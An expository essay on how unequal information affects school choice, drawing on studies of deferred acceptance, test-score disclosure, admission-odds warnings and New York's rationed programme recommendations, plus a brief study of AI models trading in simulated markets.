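When Maya visited B, she learned whether it suited her. Noah and Ivy gained because what she learned had no bearing on whether it would suit them. Families also want to know which school is better overall, but when one family learns this, the others lose.

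Suppose there are two schools with one place each. One is better for everybody, and each school is equally likely to be the better one. Maya knows which is better, Noah doesn't, and they draw lots for who chooses first. If Maya goes first, she takes the better school. If Noah goes first, he guesses, and he is right half the time. He therefore gets the better school only one time in four. If the district had assigned them by tossing a coin, he would have gotten it half the time.

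Kloosterman and Troyan (2020), in *School choice with asymmetric information*, call this the curse of acceptance. An uninformed student should think less of a school when she learns that it has a place for her, just as an auction winner should think less of the prize when she learns that the others bid less. Before the assignment, Noah thought each school had a 50 per cent chance of being the better one. Whichever school he is assigned to, the chance that it is the better one is now 25 per cent.

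The curse can be severe. In one of their examples, four students compete for one place at each of four schools under deferred acceptance. All four would rank the schools the same way, but one doesn't know the ranking and has low priority at every school. Whatever list she submits, she gets the worst school under 23 of the 24 possible rankings and the third-best under the other.

Deferred acceptance is still strategy-proof for informed students, but an uninformed student has no true ranking to report, and her best list can depend on details she is unlikely to know. In one example, an uninformed student has the second-highest priority at one school and the third-highest at another. She should first list the school where her priority is lower, but if two other students trade places in the priority order at a third school, she should first list the one where her priority is higher.

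The assignment may also be unstable. A student who works out that her assigned school is probably bad may have high enough priority to claim a place at another. In New York in 2004, more than 5,000 students appealed against their assignments under deferred acceptance, including 300 who had got their first choice. Kloosterman and Troyan cite these appeals as evidence that instability matters in practice, though families can appeal for many other reasons.

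A district could infer which schools are best from the informed students' lists and use that ranking for everyone. Kloosterman and Troyan describe a rule of this kind and advise against it. If the district is wrong about who is informed, it will overrule a family that actually prefers the school they listed first.

### A guaranteed place

They recommend changing the priorities instead, so that every student has a secure school, meaning one with enough places for that student and everyone who ranks above them there. Suppose there are two schools, and Noah has first priority at P and Maya at Q. If Noah lists P first, he is certain to get it and has an even chance that it is the better school, so Maya can no longer use what she knows at his expense.

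Listing Q first would be a mistake for Noah. Maya has priority there, so he would get Q only when she didn't want it, and he would always end up at the worse school.

Kloosterman and Troyan prove that when all students would rank the schools alike and everyone has a secure school, an uninformed student can do no better than to list that school first if the other uninformed students do the same. The outcome is stable. They then study a large district in which tastes vary but better schools are more popular. Without secure schools, uninformed students do worse under school choice than if the district assigned them to schools. With secure schools, they do no worse than under assignment, and informed students do better because they can move to schools that suit them.

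How much this protection helps a family depends on which school it is guaranteed. The model assumes that uninformed families are as likely as others to be guaranteed a good school. In practice, a guaranteed place often depends on where a family lives, and less informed families may live near weaker schools. If P were the better school only one time in five, the guarantee would give Noah the better school less often than the lottery did. Kloosterman and Troyan point out that a district can assign guaranteed places without using addresses.

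## Giving the less informed more information

The district could tell Noah which school is better instead of protecting him with a guaranteed place. He and Maya would then each get into that school half the time, up from one time in four for Noah. That closes the gap between them, but Maya loses exactly as much as Noah gains, because the same two children still fill the same two places.

Giving people more information increases the total benefit only if it improves how places are allocated. It might send a child to a place that would have stood empty, or to a school that suits her better than it suits the child she replaces. In nearly every trial of ways to inform families who know little about schools, some families used the information to choose better schools, but how much this helped children as a whole depends on how many places those schools had.

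### Test scores on one page

In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, every child has a guaranteed place at a neighbourhood school, and since 2002 parents have also been able to list three schools they would prefer. A lottery fills the popular ones. To compare schools, parents had a guide of more than 100 pages in which each school described its own strengths. When parents asked which school was best, staff at the district's advice centre suggested visiting several. The district's website showed test scores for only one school at a time.

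Hastings and Weinstein (2007), in *Information, School Choice, and Academic Achievement*, studied two changes to this. In July 2004 the federal No Child Left Behind law obliged the district to write to families at 16 schools that had many poor pupils and had missed their targets. The letter offered parents a second chance to choose and came with a three-page table of test scores for every school in the district. The parents of 1,092 of the 6,695 children in the study then chose a different school. That was 16 per cent, compared with 11 per cent in the spring. The schools they picked in July had average scores about half a standard deviation higher than the ones the same parents had picked in the spring. (Half a standard deviation is the distance between a middling pupil and one who outscores 69 per cent of the others.)

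The letter also told parents that their current school was failing, so the scores may not explain the whole response. A 2006 field experiment comes closer to isolating their effect. Hastings and Weinstein attached a single page to the choice forms, ranking the schools open to that child by test score. They randomly chose which groups of children got the page, each group coming from one school and one part of the city. Among 6,328 children at schools that were not under sanctions, 31 per cent of parents without the page chose something other than their guaranteed school. The page raised this share by about 7 percentage points and the average score of the chosen schools by 0.10 standard deviations. Among 10,134 children at schools under sanctions, whose parents were already getting the three-page table, the one-page version made no detectable difference. Parents seem to have needed the scores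 at hand when choosing, and the layout seems to have mattered much less.

The families who responded were mostly those with high-scoring schools nearby. In 2004, a family was 9 to 11 percentage points more likely to choose a new school if the schools within five miles scored a standard deviation higher. Parents with only one child in the district also responded more often, perhaps because they didn't have to get several children to different schools. Hastings and Weinstein estimate that attending a school with an average score one standard deviation higher raised a child's scores by about 0.4 standard deviations, although this estimate is only marginally significant.

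Both experiments left out the richest families, so they can't show whether the gap between rich and poor narrowed. They suggest that some poorer parents had been choosing low-scoring schools because the scores were hard to find, not because these parents cared less about scores.

### Warnings about the odds

Families also misjudge their own chances. Suppose a family lists two schools with independent draws and thinks it has an 80 per cent chance at each. It then expects only a 4 per cent chance of missing both, so it sees little reason to spend time looking for a third. If its real chance at each is 30 per cent, it has a 49 per cent chance of missing both.

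A strategy-proof rule encourages applicants to rank schools honestly, but it doesn't stop them from listing too few. Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*, tested a remedy in Chile and in New Haven, Connecticut. They warned applicants who were about to submit a list with a high risk of leaving them without a place. About 22 per cent of those warned added schools, which cut their risk by 58 per cent. They also enrolled at schools with value added, a measure of how much a school raises its pupils' scores, that was 0.10 standard deviations higher. Arteaga and colleagues trace short lists partly to overoptimism, which makes people stop searching too early.

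New Haven also offers the most direct comparison between informing families and changing the rule. The city used a version of the Boston mechanism. Families' estimates of their chances of admission were wrong by an average of 37 percentage points, according to Che and colleagues, and many didn't realise that listing a school lower reduced their chance of getting in. Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2020), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, found that families making these mistakes would be better off on average under deferred acceptance, but that the old rule would be better if families judged their chances correctly.

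In principle, good information might therefore raise welfare more than the reform. Che and colleagues report that mistaken beliefs reduce the welfare of New Haven's families by 24 per cent, compared with a best case in which everyone knew their chances and played the equilibrium under the old rule. But that best case requires every family to know its odds at every school and work out the best list from them. A warning to add a school is much easier to follow. It also works under a strategy-proof rule, so a district can use both remedies.

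Changing the rule doesn't always help the less advantaged, either. Che and colleagues describe a study by Terrier and others of England's ban on the Boston mechanism. Where some schools were selective, richer families had been avoiding popular schools that would have taken them, which left room for poorer children. After the ban, poorer children ended up at worse schools.

### Did the gaps narrow?

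Two sets of trials in New York City, by Corcoran and others and by Cohodes and others, gave every pupil at selected middle schools a list of about 25 high school programmes and advised them to apply to a mix of easier and harder ones to get into. Che and colleagues report that pupils shifted their applications towards schools with higher graduation rates, and that advantaged and disadvantaged pupils both benefited. In some cases the advantaged benefited more, so the trials did not reliably narrow the gap between the two groups.

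New York narrowed racial gaps in enrolment at good high schools when it began giving each school a letter grade in 2007. Viola Corradini found that Black and Hispanic families, who had known less about school quality, changed their choices more than white and Asian families did. The gaps shrank largely because white and Asian families cared more about who the other pupils were and so paid less attention to the grades. In her simulations, if everyone had chosen by academic quality and travel time alone, competition for the best schools would have grown and minority pupils would have received worse offers than before.

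The most encouraging result comes from Chile, where Agte and others told families their chances of admission and the quality of nearby schools. Richer pupils then no longer got into better schools, on average, than poorer pupils.

Some families can't act on good information. In Ghana, Ajayi and others gave pupils details of high schools' quality and entry standards, but many never enrolled because of distance, cost or earlier commitments. In Romania, telling families how much each school raised its pupils' scores closed only about a quarter of the gap between the schools they chose and the best they could have chosen by that measure, because parents also cared about classmates and curriculum.

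### When everyone takes the same advice

Suppose a good school has 100 places and 90 applicants. An adviser tells 60 more children that they are sure to get in, which would be true for any one of them if the others didn't apply. Half of them apply. The school now has 120 applicants and draws lots, so on average 25 of the 30 newcomers get places and 15 of the original 90 lose theirs. Only ten more children attend the school than before. If the adviser had told only 20 children, ten would have applied and the school would have had room for everyone.

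Under deferred acceptance, following the advice doesn't hurt a child whom the school turns away. The losses fall on the children whom successful newcomers displace. If those children had better alternatives than the newcomers, a district may be happy with the exchange, but beyond the first ten places the advice only moves a benefit from one child to another. In Chile, Allende and others estimated that limited places would halve the improvement in school quality that poorer families got from an information campaign. Schools' responses, such as expanding, would recover part of the loss.

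In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for New York's school department, set out to advise the city's pupils without causing this problem. Pupils there choose among more than 900 high school programmes, and Black, Hispanic and low-income pupils more often fail to apply to good programmes near home that would have admitted them. The city already tells some applicants that they have a "high" chance of admission, which means at least 99 per cent.

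Chiang and colleagues simulated the effect of telling pupils about every good programme within 45 minutes of home where they have a high chance of getting in. They used the applications of 72,197 pupils and advised only those at middle schools that rarely send anyone to the best high schools. If one in five followed the advice, 7 of the 56 good programmes would admit fewer than 80 per cent of the applicants whom the city had described as almost certain to get in. If half followed it, 15 would. Pupils with only one good programme in reach would get into it 52 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for those with five or more. If every pupil in a middle school got the same list, 41 of the 56 programmes would turn away more than half of the pupils who followed the advice.

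### Rationing the advice

Chiang and colleagues therefore limit how many pupils can receive advice about each programme. They begin with no limits and hand out the recommendations. They then let a random share of pupils put a recommended programme at the top of their list, and run the city's assignment rule. If a programme turns away too many applicants who had a high chance of admission, they lower its limit and repeat the process until every programme passes.

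The next step is to share out the remaining recommendations. A pupil's first recommendation counts for more than a second, so that as many pupils as possible get advice. For 1,304 pupils, the only programme that qualified was the school Bronx Latin. A plan that counts all recommendations equally would give many of the recommendations for Bronx Latin to pupils who could also get advice about other programmes.

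The table shows the simulated results when one pupil in five follows the advice.

| Plan | Recommendations | Pupils who get any | Success rate of those who apply | Pupils placed in a recommended programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limits | 26,325 | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Limits only | 16,175 | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| Limits, spread widely | 16,175 | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

If half the pupils follow the advice, the limits reduce placements only slightly, from 2,589 to 2,515, but they spare many families a rejection after the city has told them they were safe. The limits also help the pupils with the fewest options most. At the lower rate of take-up, pupils with one good programme in reach get in 76 per cent of the time with the limits, compared with 52 per cent without them.

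Some applicants lose places even when the advice is rationed. Applicants with a "medium" chance see their average success rate fall from 64 to 49 per cent. Of the pupils who lose places, 13 per cent come from the middle schools the plan is meant to help, and 76 per cent are from families poor enough to qualify for free or cheap school meals, compared with 86 per cent of those who gain places. So the plan moves places towards poorer pupils, but most of the pupils who lose them are also poor.

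### The trial in New York

In autumn 2025 the school department emailed the parents of 444 pupils with lists of programmes chosen by this method. A control group of 822 got only the usual messages. Chiang and colleagues first randomly assigned whole middle schools to have none, half or all of their eligible pupils get the emails, then drew lots within the schools assigned to half. For comparison, they worked out which programmes they would have recommended to each control pupil. They used only 15 programmes and set cautious limits meant to keep the success rate of high-chance applicants above 95 per cent even if 40 per cent of pupils took the advice.

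Of the pupils whose parents got an email, 16.4 per cent listed a recommended programme, compared with 10.5 per cent of the control group, a statistically significant difference. The evidence that the emails helped pupils get into one is weaker (p = 0.07): 5.6 per cent did so, compared with 3.3 per cent of the control group, or about ten extra children. No programme rejected a pupil to whom the researchers had recommended it, but only 25 pupils could have been rejected, because the others who listed one got into a programme they had ranked higher.

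The emails worked, as far as they did, by saving parents the search for information that a determined parent could have found. It is less clear whether the children are better off. The average graduation rate at the schools they got into was only 0.3 points higher, well within the margin of error, and some parents said in a survey that the programmes didn't match their child's interests.

We can't learn much from the trial about disparities across the city. The middle schools it targeted supply about a third of the pupils entering high school but only 11.5 per cent of the pupils at the best high schools, and ten more children there won't change that. Among the pupils in the trial, Chiang and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed by income, race or sex, though with so few pupils they could easily have missed a difference.

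The method also depends on one year resembling the next. When Chiang and colleagues recalculated the limits from the following year's applications, 4 of the 15 programmes had become so popular that their limits fell to zero.

### Holding some of it back

To protect disadvantaged families from extra competition, Corradini also suggests that the city could publish broad grades for most schools, and precise ratings only for the schools these families are most likely to choose. In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025) use a model to examine whether partial information might be fairer than full information.

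A college or a lender scores each person by a weighted sum of their characteristics, with fixed weights. People can improve their characteristics at a cost that rises with the square of the improvement, and the advantaged group has lower costs. People see the weights with a random error, and the scorer decides how large the error is. The model doesn't limit the number of places, so one person's higher score never hurts anyone else. That is a large omission if we want to apply the model to scarce goods.

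Suppose there is only one characteristic, and its true weight is 1. Improving it by e costs an advantaged person e²/2 and a disadvantaged person e². Both groups start with an estimate of 0.5 for the weight, with a standard deviation of 1, and combine it sensibly with whatever they learn. Their average gains after costs are as follows.

| What people learn about the weight | Advantaged | Disadvantaged | Gap |
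| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The exact figure | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A figure with a standard error of 1.4 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Nothing | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The gap is smallest in the middle row, but so are both groups' gains. People's first guess was closer to the truth than they realised, and the unreliable figure moved them away from it. In this example a disadvantaged person always gains half as much as an advantaged one, so the gap can shrink only if both gain less. With several characteristics the two groups' gains need not rise and fall together, but full information is still best for each group.

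The gap is smallest at an intermediate level of precision only if people are unsure enough about their first guess, relative to how wrong it is. Otherwise the gap keeps narrowing as the information gets vaguer. If people take an unreliable figure at face value, the advantaged can end up worse off than the disadvantaged, because effort is easier for them and they waste more of it. Avasarala and colleagues present this as a trade-off between fairness and welfare. It seems a poor one for the disadvantaged, who would give up part of their own gain so that others lose more.

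### Traders who know each other's values

Information about rivals can reduce the total gain even when there is no shortage of places. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had copies of ten AI language models trade with one another, each told to maximise its own gain. In a double auction, three buyers and three sellers each named a single price, and the highest bids were matched with the lowest asking prices. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6 per cent of the possible gains when the traders knew only how the others' values and costs ranked, but 64.1 per cent when they knew the exact figures. Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4 to 62.1 per cent. The right buyers were still matched with the right sellers, but sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so many pairs who could both have gained didn't trade. In bilateral trade, where two traders swapped goods and could talk first,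 exact figures raised Claude Sonnet 5's share of the possible gains from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 97.7 to 90.8. Exact figures helped nearly every model when there were ten kinds of goods to swap instead of two, because good exchanges were harder to find. Each model played each market only once under each condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

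### Which information adds to the total

A trader who knew a rival's exact value could use it mostly to demand a better price. Telling people how long a queue is can do similar harm when it starts a rush. Telling people about their own position is much safer. A warning that leads a family to a school with spare places takes nothing from anyone, and Artemov and Pan found in the laboratory that people also used their time better when they knew their own priority.

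Information about how well a school suits a particular child is nearly as safe to give out, because it leads different children to want different schools. A ranking of which schools are best for everyone is more like news of the harvest in Hirshleifer's example, since it is worth a great deal to a single family but much less to families as a group. Publishing the ranking can still be worthwhile, because better-informed families often have it already and a district may want poorer children to get a fair share of the best places. But the number of those places is limited, so the district should expect other children to get fewer of them.

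Chiang and colleagues estimate that point for New York. If every eligible pupil followed the rationed advice, the 15 programmes in the trial could take 873 of the 4,982 pupils who qualified for it, compared with the 42 who got in that year. To place more of them, the city would have to turn away other applicants with a high chance or open more places.
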